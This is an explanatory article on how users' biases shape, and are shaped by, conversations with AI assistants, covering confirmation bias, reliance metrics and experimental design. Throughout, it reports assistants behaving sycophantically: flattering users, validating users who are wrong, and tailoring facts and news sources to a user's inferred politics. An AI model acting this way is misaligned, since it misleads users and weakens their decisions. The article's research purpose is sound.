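# How users' biases shape, and are shaped by, conversations with AI assistants

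## What is a user's bias, and where can a conversation with an assistant change it?

An AI assistant is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing with plausible words. A person types a question or remark, the assistant replies, and the person can continue the conversation. The best-known assistant is OpenAI's ChatGPT. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had reached 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and lists life advice, money, job search, medicine and law among the subjects on which people consult such systems. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI.

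People bring beliefs, hunches and habits of judgement to conversations with AI assistants. Psychologists had studied such habits for decades before chatbots existed. Researchers who study assistants also examine how the user's leanings change the replies, and how the replies change what the user believes, decides and trusts.

### Bias and its standard

Researchers need a narrower meaning of "biased" than the everyday one, which is often little more than "has an opinion". The philosopher Thomas Kelly proposes that a bias is a systematic departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. A biased coin departs from the even odds of a fair one, and a biased referee departs from impartiality. A referee who makes random mistakes against both teams is bad at the job but not biased, because the mistakes aren't systematic.

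The review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this definition too wide. Someone who mispronounces the same word every time departs systematically from a standard, but few people would call that a bias. Kelly replies that he wants to capture the theoretically important notion, even if it strays from ordinary usage at the margins. The wide definition does little harm in experiments, provided the researchers state which standard they mean.

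Researchers have to state their standard for bias because standards can conflict. People who once believed that the sun circles the earth were following the evidence they had. They fail the standard of accuracy but meet the standard of correct updating, which requires people to change their confidence by as much as the evidence warrants, so the reviewer sees no bias in them. Similarly, suppose someone consults an assistant about a belief she is 80 per cent sure of, meets a good argument she had overlooked, and ends up 50 per cent sure. Her confidence fell a great deal without bias, and staying at 80 per cent would have been biased. A change in the direction or certainty of a belief is therefore not evidence of bias until someone has said what the person should have concluded.

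### One exchange, step by step

Nora and her friend Paul have booked a weekend away. Two days before the trip, Nora cancels because work has worn her out. Paul, who has paid for the room and can't get a refund, sends her an angry message. That night Nora asks an assistant whether she was right to cancel.

This question has no answer key. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) name relationship advice as an area without clear benchmarks for a correct answer, so researchers have to find a substitute. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, took cases from an online forum where strangers vote on who behaved badly. Another standard is consistency, or treating like cases alike, which Kelly discusses as symmetry. If Nora would have called Paul selfish for cancelling in the same way, her verdict on herself fails that test, regardless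 of who was right.

**Prior belief.** Suppose Nora is 70 per cent sure she was right. Whether she is biased depends on how she treats the evidence from here on, not on the belief itself. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are partial to what one already believes or expects, which includes giving favourable evidence too much weight. Nickerson regards it as mostly unwitting. Unlike a defence lawyer, who builds a one-sided case on purpose, Nora simply remembers her three weeks of overtime more readily than the shifts Paul swapped to get the weekend free. People show the same partiality when testing ideas in which they have no stake, but a stake makes it stronger. Nickerson quotes the psychologist Thurstone, who remarked in 1924 that people weigh a quarrel between strangers intelligently but lose this ability when the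 quarrel is their own.

**Wording of the question.** Nora types, "Was it OK to cancel, given that I was completely exhausted?" Her question includes the verdict she prefers and her best argument for it, but doesn't mention the room. Confirmation bias could explain the wording, and so could a more innocent habit. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) describes this habit as the positive test strategy, in which people test a hypothesis by examining cases where it predicts a "yes".

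The standard illustration is a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The experimenter has a secret rule for sets of three numbers and reveals that 2, 4, 6 fits it. Participants try to work out the rule by proposing other sets and hearing "yes" or "no" each time. Many guess something like "numbers increasing by 2", try 6, 8, 10 and similar sets, and grow confident as they keep hearing "yes". But the secret rule is "increasing numbers", so every set that fits their guess also fits the rule, and testing only such sets can't expose the mistake. They could expose it by trying a set they expect to fail, such as 2, 4, 7.

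Wason read this as a search for confirmation. Klayman and Ha showed that the trouble lies in how the guess happens to relate to the truth. With the guess held at "increasing by 2", different secret rules give different results:

| Secret rule | Testing a set that fits the guess | Testing a set that does not fit the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers (guess too narrow) | Always "yes"; the error stays hidden | 2, 4, 7 gets a "yes" and exposes the error |
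| Three even numbers (guess overlaps the rule) | 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" and exposes the error | 4, 6, 2 gets a "yes" and exposes the error |
| Consecutive even numbers (guess too broad) | 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" and exposes the error | Always "no"; the error stays hidden |

In the last case only positive tests can reveal the mistake. Klayman and Ha conclude that the strategy is often a good rule of thumb, and that people fall back on it when they lack specific information or the task is demanding. Unlike confirmation bias, it can be used by someone who doesn't want any particular answer.

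It can still mislead Nora. If she was in the right, one would expect to find a decent reason for cancelling, so she checks for a decent reason and finds one. The trouble is that people who are in the wrong usually have decent reasons too. Nickerson explains the point with the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

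p(observation | hypothesis true) / p(observation | hypothesis false)

When the ratio is close to 1, the observation is almost no evidence, however well it fits. It would be more useful for Nora to ask what Paul could fairly hold against her. She could probably think of something. In one study that Nickerson describes, participants could give reasons against their own view when a researcher asked for them, though they rarely did so unprompted.

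**The reply.** The assistant's own tendencies, above all sycophancy, can shape its reply. In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters the powerful for gain, and all five dictionaries compared in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mention the gain. An assistant has nothing to gain from Nora. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the main difference from human sycophancy, and traces an assistant's sycophancy to training and design that favour agreement. In research on assistants, the word refers to a tendency in the replies to agree with, favour or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. Usage is not settled, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) records that one pair of researchers changed their term from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper.

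The words "beyond what the facts warrant" are essential to the definition, because agreeing with Nora is a good reply if she was right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes genuine agreement with a correct claim from sycophantic agreement, where a model echoes a false claim instead of giving the answer it would otherwise have produced.

Du and colleagues distinguish between sycophancy toward factual errors, interpretations and feelings. An assistant might confirm Nora's false claim that the law requires hotels to refund any booking, accept her theory that Paul only cares about money, or, when she writes that she is furious, assure her that anyone would be. Cheng and colleagues add social sycophancy, which is affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Checking only whether the assistant agrees with the user's explicit claims would miss this form. If Nora had written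 "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" would affirm her actions even though it contradicts her statement.

A reply's content and its tone can each be sycophantic, and Conlon and Schwardmann measure both. For content, they look at which considerations the assistant raises for and against the user's initial leaning, and for tone, at how agreeable and flattering its language is. A reply to Nora with sycophantic content would list reasons to put one's health first and leave out the money Paul has lost. One with a sycophantic tone would compliment her on her rare self-awareness in asking. Either can occur alone, since a reply might open with that compliment and then advise her to pay for the room. For this reason, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) treats excessive praise as a separate problem. Its measure also needs a standard, so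 it counts praise as excessive when it goes beyond what the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability warrant. Congratulations for adding 5 and 5 are fine for a child but would seem absurd to a professor of mathematics.

Sycophancy also makes an assistant's agreement weaker evidence that the user is right. Suppose an assistant agrees with 90 out of 100 users who are right and 80 out of 100 who are wrong. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is 90/80, or 1.125, which should raise Nora's confidence that she is right from 70 per cent to about 72. A blunt friend might agree with the same 90 but only 30 of those who are wrong. If Nora reads the assistant's reply as she would read that friend's, she uses a ratio of 3 and her confidence rises to about 88 per cent.

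**Reading the reply.** Confirmation bias can act again here, since Nora may linger over the supportive paragraph and skim the one about the room. A one-sided reply may not seem weak to her. Nickerson cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron in which many people rated one-sided arguments higher than two-sided ones.

Two further biases belong to this step. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it and using one's own judgement. An assistant's fluent, confident prose makes this easy. Anchoring is the pull of a first number or answer on a later judgement, even when that first number carries no information. If the reply suggests offering Paul 50 euros, Nora may settle on 60, although on her own she would have thought of 150. This can happen even if she doesn't regard the assistant as an authority, whereas automation bias requires some deference to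 the machine.

**Changed belief and action.** Nora now feels 90 per cent sure, and she relies on the assistant by sending Paul the message it drafted. Ibrahim and colleagues define reliance as an act and trust as an attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects good things from the other party. The two often occur together, but Nora might send the draft without much trust in it because it is late and she is tired. She might also trust the advice and never act on it.

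Over-reliance means following an assistant when its answer is wrong or beyond its competence. One example from Ibrahim and colleagues is a programmer who accepts suggested code that has a security hole. Under-reliance means rejecting an assistant's correct answer in favor of one's own wrong one. Nora would do this if the assistant correctly told her that she owed Paul for the room and she dismissed this because she thought a machine knows nothing about friendship.

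It is harder to decide what counts as "wrong" in a quarrel than in code. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging such cases by whether the person who relied on the assistant got what they wanted, perhaps weeks later. Researchers can measure that, but it depends partly on luck, since excellent advice will fail if Paul is in no mood to forgive.

Nora next asks, "How do I tell him he overreacted?" She now starts from her new belief and no longer asks who was right. Her memory may reinforce that belief. Nickerson describes experiments by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn in which participants recalled evidence as more consistent with their theories than it had been. Nobody else is present to object, either. Du and colleagues note that flattery between people often has witnesses, while an assistant's usually has none. They propose the untested hypothesis that an assistant can reduce the harm by asking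 the user to explain or reconsider. It could ask Nora, for example, whether Paul's anger might have another explanation.

### Two directions of influence, and an open dispute

Users influence an assistant through how they word their questions, and the assistant influences them through its replies. The user's influence matters a great deal for sycophancy because, as Du and colleagues observe, assistants mostly go along with a view only after the user has revealed it. When both influences work together, the user will probably leave the conversation holding their original opinion more firmly.

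Researchers disagree about whether this happens in practice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that replies confirming a person's view make them more certain without bringing them closer to the truth, even if they update their beliefs correctly. Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic assistant became more convinced that they were in the right. By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to a default model, one not instructed to agree more than usual, on average moved people's choices away from their initial leaning.

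Cheng and colleagues measured how right people felt about a personal conflict, and compared a sycophantic assistant with a non-sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices in 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market, and compared talking to an assistant with having no conversation. Both results could therefore be true of Nora. After talking to an agreeable assistant, she might be less sure of herself than if she had brooded alone, but surer than if she had talked to a franker assistant.

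## How are reliance and belief change measured?

To tell whether an assistant changed a user's mind, researchers need a record of what the user thought beforehand. Most experiments on reliance get this record from a procedure called the judge-advisor system. A participant, the "judge", answers a question alone, sees the answer of an "advisor", which may be a person or a machine, and then answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them used a sequence of this kind.

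### How far an answer moves

When the answers are numbers, researchers usually calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a woman guesses that her town has 40 restaurants, an assistant puts the number at 80, and she settles on 60. Her weight on advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.5. The score is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. It falls below 0 when people move away from the advice and rises above 1 when they overshoot it, but *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) puts such cases at perhaps less than 5 per cent. The score is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because the formula then divides by zero.

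Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, all from before ChatGPT existed. People moved their estimates 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37 per cent when the description was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested the advice would be good. Bailey and colleagues treat 50 per cent as the rational weight and conclude that people generally listen to advice too little.

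That benchmark holds only if judge and advisor are equally accurate. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, work out the best weight for other cases. They assume that both estimates scatter around the true value, independently of each other, and measure each person's inaccuracy by the error variance, the average squared distance from the truth:

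best weight on advice = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

The best weight on the advice is 0.5 when the judge's and advisor's errors have equal variance. If the judge's variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, the best weight is 0.75, and the woman in the restaurant example should have moved to 70. If her variance is 1 and the advisor's is 3, the best weight is 0.25, and she should have moved only to 50. Moving to 60 would not have made her more accurate on average, because the average of the two estimates has an error variance of (1 + 3) / 4 = 1, the same as her own guess. If the advisor's variance were above 3, a weight of 0.5 would make her less accurate than keeping her own guess.

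A sycophantic assistant breaks the assumption that advice is independent of the user's guess. Suppose the assistant would have answered 80, but the woman mentions her guess of 40 first and it replies 60. If she again moves halfway, to 50, her weight on advice is still 0.5. But the 60 was already an even mix of her guess and the assistant's original answer, so she has moved only a quarter of the way to its independent estimate of 80. Weight on advice doesn't measure how far the assistant moved towards the user. Researchers have to measure that separately by varying the opinion that the user reveals.

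An average weight may also not match anyone's behaviour in the sample. Bednarik and Schultze cite four experiments in which people picked one of the two estimates in close to half of the cases and averaged them in only about a fifth. If six people in ten ignore the advice and the other four adopt it fully, the average weight is 0.4, although nobody moved 40 per cent of the way towards the advice.

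### Taking good advice and resisting bad advice

Weight on advice doesn't record whether the advice was any good. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore propose two ratios, each for one kind of disagreement between the first answer and the advice:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

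relative self-reliance = right answers kept / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

In an invented example, Ana and Ben each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, see an assistant's answers, and then give their final answers. Their first answers match each other.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Ana ends up agreeing with the advice | Ben ends up agreeing with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
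| Right | Right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| All | | 100 | 78 | 78 |

Ana's relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.8, and Ben's is 12/30, or 0.4. When they were right and the assistant was wrong, Ana kept her answer in 16 of 20 cases and Ben in 4, so their relative self-reliance is 0.8 and 0.2. Yet both agreed with the assistant in 78 per cent of cases, so the agreement rate doesn't distinguish them. Raees and Papangelis found this measure in 8 of their 22 studies. Studies often report it with the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer. The switch fraction also appears in 8 of the 22 studies, and it doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben either, since both switched in 28 of 50 disagreements.

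Ana and Ben each started with 60 right answers, and the assistant had 70. Ana finished with 80, more than she or the assistant got alone, which meets Schemmer and colleagues' condition for calling reliance appropriate. Ben finished with 56, four fewer than if he had ignored the assistant.

Both ratios leave out the 50 cases in which the first answer and the advice already matched. When a person keeps an answer that matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether she relied on the advice or on her own judgement, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. An older measure of over-reliance includes these cases and counts how often people end up with the same wrong answer as the assistant. By that measure, Ana over-relied on 14 of the assistant's 30 wrong answers, or 47 per cent, although she gave up a right answer only 4 times.

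The exclusion makes sense for measuring reliance but is less suited to studying sycophancy. When an assistant repeats a user's mistake, the user has no reason to switch answers, and neither ratio changes. Any harm would come from the user becoming more confident in the mistake or no longer looking for a better answer. Experiments therefore need confidence ratings from before and after the advice, which Schemmer and colleagues collected on a seven-point scale.

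Their own experiment used a text classifier as the advisor, so its results are weak evidence about chatbots, but it shows why the ratios are useful. Two hundred participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the researchers picked the reviews so that half of the classifier's verdicts were wrong. People who saw only the verdict switched to right advice in 29.59 per cent of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 71.87 per cent. In a second group, which also saw the words that had most influenced each verdict, the first ratio was higher, at 38.87 per cent, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while the second ratio was almost the same.

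Other explanations can push the two ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at accepting right advice than explanations that listed influential features, but worse at resisting wrong advice than no explanation at all. A single score can hide this tradeoff, because people who follow more advice of every kind will score better overall if most of the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

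### Comparison with correct updating

These measures judge a decision by how it turned out. Suppose an assistant is right nine times in ten on some kind of question, and the user has nothing better to go on. Following it is the correct decision every time, but the usual definition counts it as over-reliance whenever the assistant is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition leads to contradictions. People with AI help often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they follow it too little. Yet researchers find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they follow it too much.

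Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare this with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often the person and the AI are right on each kind of question, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies on the AI if their level is above the ideal decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is below.

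To apply this to Ana and Ben, suppose that 28 of each person's 50 disagreements with the assistant concern dates and 22 concern local customs. The assistant is right in 27 of the disagreements about dates and 3 of those about customs. An ideal decision-maker would follow it on dates and keep her own answers on customs. She would get 46 disagreements right (27 on dates and 19 on customs) and 86 questions right in all. Her reliance level would be 28/50, or 56 per cent, the same as Ana's and Ben's, so neither of them over-relies or under-relies in this sense. Ana falls 6 points short of the ideal and Ben 30 because they follow the assistant on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss. To correct it, Ben needs to learn that the assistant's answers about customs are poor, and telling him to trust it less would not teach him that.

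Researchers can check beliefs against the same benchmark. The sycophantic assistant's agreement had a likelihood ratio of 1.125, so it should have raised Nora's belief only from 70 per cent to about 72. She ended at 90, which would be correct if the ratio were about 3.9.

The true ratio is hard to find. Researchers know it when they set the assistant's error rate themselves, or when the evidence is something like draws from an urn of coloured balls. In an ordinary conversation, the reply also contains reasons, and Nora may have been right to give a good reason more weight than the assistant's agreement alone.

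### Behaviour during the conversation

In a chat, the assistant rarely gives just one piece of advice for the user to accept or refuse. Ibrahim and colleagues imagine a user who must choose between two options and hears arguments for both. If she accepts the assistant's argument for the option it recommends but then picks the other, it is unclear whether she relied on the assistant. For writing and similar tasks, they suggest measuring how much of the assistant's text the user keeps, for instance by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the assistant's draft into the user's final version. They also suggest recording whether users click on sources. Someone who adopts nearly everything and checks nothing may be over-relying on the assistant even when its answers are right.

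Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for such signs in records of clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Their 77 participants worked with GPT-4, already an old model when the study appeared. They ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the model to give plausible false information and, in at least the first two tasks, to stand by it when questioned. For the summary and the trip, a participant's over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the final text. For the ranking, it was based on how much worse the participant did with the assistant than without it.

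The researchers cut the records into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar stretches of behaviour by computer, and looked for groups whose members had unusually high or low scores. They found five patterns:

- When planning the trip, people with high scores copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low scores did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
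- People with low scores tended to begin by reading the task. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high scores.
- In the ranking task, those with high scores went back to the assistant for each item, whereas those with low scores read its reply and then finished the ranking alone.
- In the summaries, high scores went with rough scrolling and long pastes, low scores with small corrections at particular places.
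- Nine people with high scores paused and questioned the assistant's answer, then adopted it anyway.

The last pattern shows why it would be a mistake to count every follow-up question as a check. One participant asked the assistant for the results, discussed the points of disagreement with it and reported that "it convinced me". The assistant's answer was fixed, so asking it again tested little, and the participant would have had to look the fact up elsewhere to check it.

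All five patterns are correlations. Each task had a 15-minute limit, so heavy copying could reflect haste as much as misplaced confidence, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same patterns. The over-reliance scores also describe a whole task, not individual actions such as pasting a paragraph. The patterns can suggest where to look for over-reliance, but they can't show that a given user was over-relying.

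### Belief change and the choice of comparison group

Researchers measure belief change by asking people to rate their view before and after a conversation, for example from 0 ("certainly wrong") to 100 ("certainly right"). They then have to express the change relative to each person's initial leaning. If supporters of a policy move up 10 points and an equal number of opponents move down 10, the average rating stays the same even though everyone's view has become more extreme. Researchers can also measure the distance between the two groups' average ratings to see whether they moved apart.

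Even a correctly scored change means little on its own. In a hypothetical experiment, all participants start out 70 per cent sure that they are right about a quarrel, and those who talk to an agreeable assistant end up 76 per cent sure.

| Comparison group | Confidence afterwards | Difference made by the agreeable assistant | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 78 | −2 | Does the conversation make people surer than no conversation would? |
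| Chat with a neutral assistant | 71 | +5 | Does the agreement itself make them surer? |
| Chat with a disagreeing assistant | 60 | +16 | How much depends on which side the assistant takes? |
| Chat with an agreeable person | 80 | −4 | Does an assistant affect people differently from a human partner? |

The same 76 could therefore be used to claim that agreeable assistants make people less certain or that they make people much more certain. The no-chat control comes closest to showing whether Nora should open the assistant at all, if she would otherwise have thought about the quarrel alone. If she would have called a friend, the human partner is the better comparison.

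The other groups help identify the cause. A neutral assistant discusses the quarrel without taking sides, so the two chats differ mainly in agreement. Researchers sometimes use a chat about an unrelated subject instead, which controls for the time spent and the novelty of chatting but not for thinking about the quarrel. A disagreeing assistant produces the largest contrast, which is also the easiest to misread. In the table, 10 of the 16 points come from disagreement lowering people's confidence, and only 6 from agreement raising it. The human comparison also needs care, because a friend's messages will probably be shorter and less polished than an assistant's. Researchers can test whether it matters that the partner is a machine by showing everyone the same messages and varying only who the sender is said to be.

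### What can go wrong

The commonest statistical trap is regression to the mean. Any single rating contains some accident of mood or attention, so people who give an extreme rating will on average give a less extreme one the next time. The expected second rating is

average of the group + r × (first rating − average of the group)

where r is the correlation between two ratings taken without any influence in between. If the average is 50 and r is 0.8, people who first rated their certainty at 90 will average 82 the second time, having talked to nobody. Suppose that a conversation truly hardens their view by 5 points. They will come out at 87, and a researcher who looks only at before and after will report that the assistant moderated them. A no-chat group that gives both ratings would drop to 82 and reveal the hardening. This makes the control especially valuable for claims like Conlon and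 Schwardmann's, that a default assistant moves people away from their initial leaning. Judge-advisor experiments face a related problem, because some people would revise their first answer on second thoughts without any advice.

Participants may also guess the study's aim. Someone who rates her view, chats with an assistant and then meets the same question again can easily work out that the researchers expect a change, and may change her answer to please them or resist changing it. Unrelated questions and a delay make the purpose less obvious. A comparison group that goes through the same steps also helps, but only if its members would form the same expectation. Instructions can distort the results more directly. Liu and colleagues told participants to complete the tasks with the assistant and to take the work seriously, and warned that their pay might otherwise be cut. Some of the reliance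 they recorded may therefore reflect obedience to these instructions.

Reliance has to be observed, because people's own reports of it don't reliably match their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between self-reported reliance and actually following the AI's recommendations, so self-reports accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was almost identical in the two groups, although one followed correct advice more often.

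Paid choices partly solve this. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer, so participants who followed advice just to please the researchers risked losing money. But the sums are usually small, and payment for accuracy requires a correct answer, so nobody can pay Nora for being right about Paul. A researcher could offer her a real choice, such as whether to send him money for the room, but that would also depend on her generosity and her bank balance. Cheng and colleagues asked people to rate how right they felt, which measures belief more directly but is easier to answer insincerely.

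Many studies now use language models to rate texts that would take people weeks to read. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 look for the planted errors in participants' travel plans, though they call it a "logical paradox" to have an error-prone model judge correctness. This is less of a problem in their study because they knew in advance which errors to look for. There is no such list when a model rates whether a conversation was "balanced" or a user "open-minded", and the model may favor the same kinds of responses as the assistant it is rating. Ibrahim and colleagues used three models to label reports of AI incidents, counted a case as over-reliance only when all three agreed, and had one author validate the ratings. Requiring agreement filters out errors made by only one model but not errors that all three share, and two of the three came from OpenAI. A stronger check is to have several people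 rate a sample of the same texts without knowing which experimental group each one came from.

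## How do a user's views change what the assistant says?

A user's opinion can affect a reply through the wording of the question, even if the assistant has no tendency to please. Someone who asks about the benefits of coffee will mostly read about benefits. An assistant may also adapt to what it has inferred or stored about the user, and its training may have taught it to agree with whatever opinion it detects. These influences need different fixes, since an assistant that no longer flattered users would still answer one-sided questions as asked.

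### One-sided questions

Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran 21 studies with 9,906 people, mostly using Google, for *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. They argue that people's prior beliefs influence their search terms and that search tools return whatever best matches those terms, so the results do little to change those beliefs.

The link between beliefs and search terms is fairly weak. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and bitcoin, and wrote a search term for each. A rater who didn't know the hypothesis judged which way each term leaned. The share of terms that leaned at all ranged from 9 per cent for crime rates to 34 per cent for the economic effects of coronavirus. Beliefs and search terms correlated at 0.13 to 0.24, so beliefs accounted for at most 6 per cent of the variation in the terms.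 The correlation was higher, at 0.34, among 713 other people who chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 per cent of them said they had searched to confirm what they believed. People don't always know their own motives, but that result fits Klayman and Ha's positive test strategy better than a wish to be proved right.

Search terms have a stronger effect on what people believe afterwards. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people a reply from ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The replies acknowledged the other side, yet the two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates differed by about half a standard deviation. In a related check with Google, 251 people saw identical results under different search terms, and their beliefs did not differ, so the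 content of the results affected beliefs rather than the wording of the assigned term.

In one study, 751 people rated how healthy they thought caffeine was, searched Google, and then rated it again. Each extra point in the first rating went with 0.64 extra points in the second among people who wrote their own search term, and 0.55 among people told to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". The measured lean of the search term towards benefits or risks accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, so people mostly kept their beliefs for other reasons.

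An assistant can compensate for a one-sided question by answering more broadly than the user asked. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half got the most relevant answer, and half got an answer with several perspectives. People who got the broad answer took a more positive view of ageing on average, and found the reply just as useful and relevant as the other group did. That comparison is of average beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the views of people who started on opposite sides became more similar.

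Chat may itself make people's questions more one-sided. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) gave 115 Americans either an ordinary web search or one of two chat systems that ran on GPT-4, now an old model. For each topic, such as universal health care, all the systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. On average, the share of a person's queries that favoured their existing view exceeded the share that went against it by 1 percentage point with web search and by 15 and 16 points with the two chat systems. At three and a half queries per person, that is about one extra query favouring the existing view for every two chat users.

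The extra queries had mixed effects. Participants' stated attitudes and essays did not differ between the systems. But when everyone later rated two new articles, the chat users preferred the one on their own side by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for the web searchers. In a second experiment with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues instructed some versions of the chat system to take the user's side or the opposite one. The version that shared the user's opinion made people's queries even more one-sided.

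A blank chat box can narrow even a search that has nothing to do with opinions. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026), 362 residents of New York and New Jersey searched about 4,000 live events for one they would like to attend. People who had only a chat window searched an average of 1.10 of the three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre), compared with 1.87 for those with drop-down menus and 1.62 for those with both. Chat users also asked more often for things that weren't in the catalogue, such as "food related events". The system kept no user profiles, so the narrowing came from people's own guesses about what was available.

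People with chat alone valued the event they chose at $24.97 on average, compared with $30.44 for people with both chat and menus. People with menus alone were in between, at $27.93, and did not differ reliably from either group. It made no difference which of three OpenAI models wrote the replies, even though one had been released only that month or the month before. But the same retrieval step picked the events for all three models, so this comparison tested only the wording of the replies.

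Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025), in *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, argue that ChatGPT can give users false information that fits their views and that they then don't check. They asked 114 people in India and Ireland to use either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google to find out which LGBTQIA+ politicians had won office. On the first Indian question, 3 of 25 ChatGPT users received the right answer, compared with 24 of 25 Google users.

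This shows that the old model was unreliable on the subject. The part about users' views relies on interviews with 23 participants, whose accounts conflict. One person found it "normal" to read that India had four such members of parliament, because acceptance was growing. Another called the same kind of news "a surprising revelation". Of the 22 wrong answers to that first question, 16 said that India had never elected such a legislator, which is not what a liberal user would hope to hear. The study provides stronger evidence that people accept wrong answers than that their opinions cause them.

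### What the assistant infers and remembers

An assistant can respond to opinions that don't appear in the question. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, with three user personas. The first held four opinions typical of Republican voters in the United States, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. The second held the opposite opinions, and the third stated none. The researchers entered the opinions either as custom instructions, a text box whose contents apply to every later conversation, or through the memory feature, which stores details from past conversations. They then opened new conversations and asked eight questions on other subjects.

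The replies to the Republican persona mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and those to the Democratic persona "democracy" and "global". Memory and custom instructions had similar effects. The replies to the persona without opinions were closest in vocabulary to those for the Democratic persona with custom instructions. If that holds more widely, adaptation will be easier to notice for conservative users, because the default replies start further from their views. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from three accounts and the researchers' own reading of the texts, and an assistant's replies also vary between runs.

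Users have limited control over what an assistant remembers. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated their statements up to ten times without ChatGPT storing any of them, and succeeded only when they discussed their reasons with it. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes a study of 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users, in which the system had created 96 per cent of the memories without being asked. The article also describes research at MIT and Penn State that used 38 people's interactions to test several models with and without memory. With memory, the models were more likely to validate people who were wrong and to fit a news update to the user's political perspective.

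*AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, reports the widest differences. It had language models play users with various political outlooks and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never named their ideology. The chatbots recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. In 60 to 90 per cent of conversations they moved towards the user's initial viewpoint, most strongly with extreme personas. They sometimes encouraged the user to take real-world action. A model playing a committed partisan may express its views more consistently than a person would, so these percentages may not apply to ordinary users.

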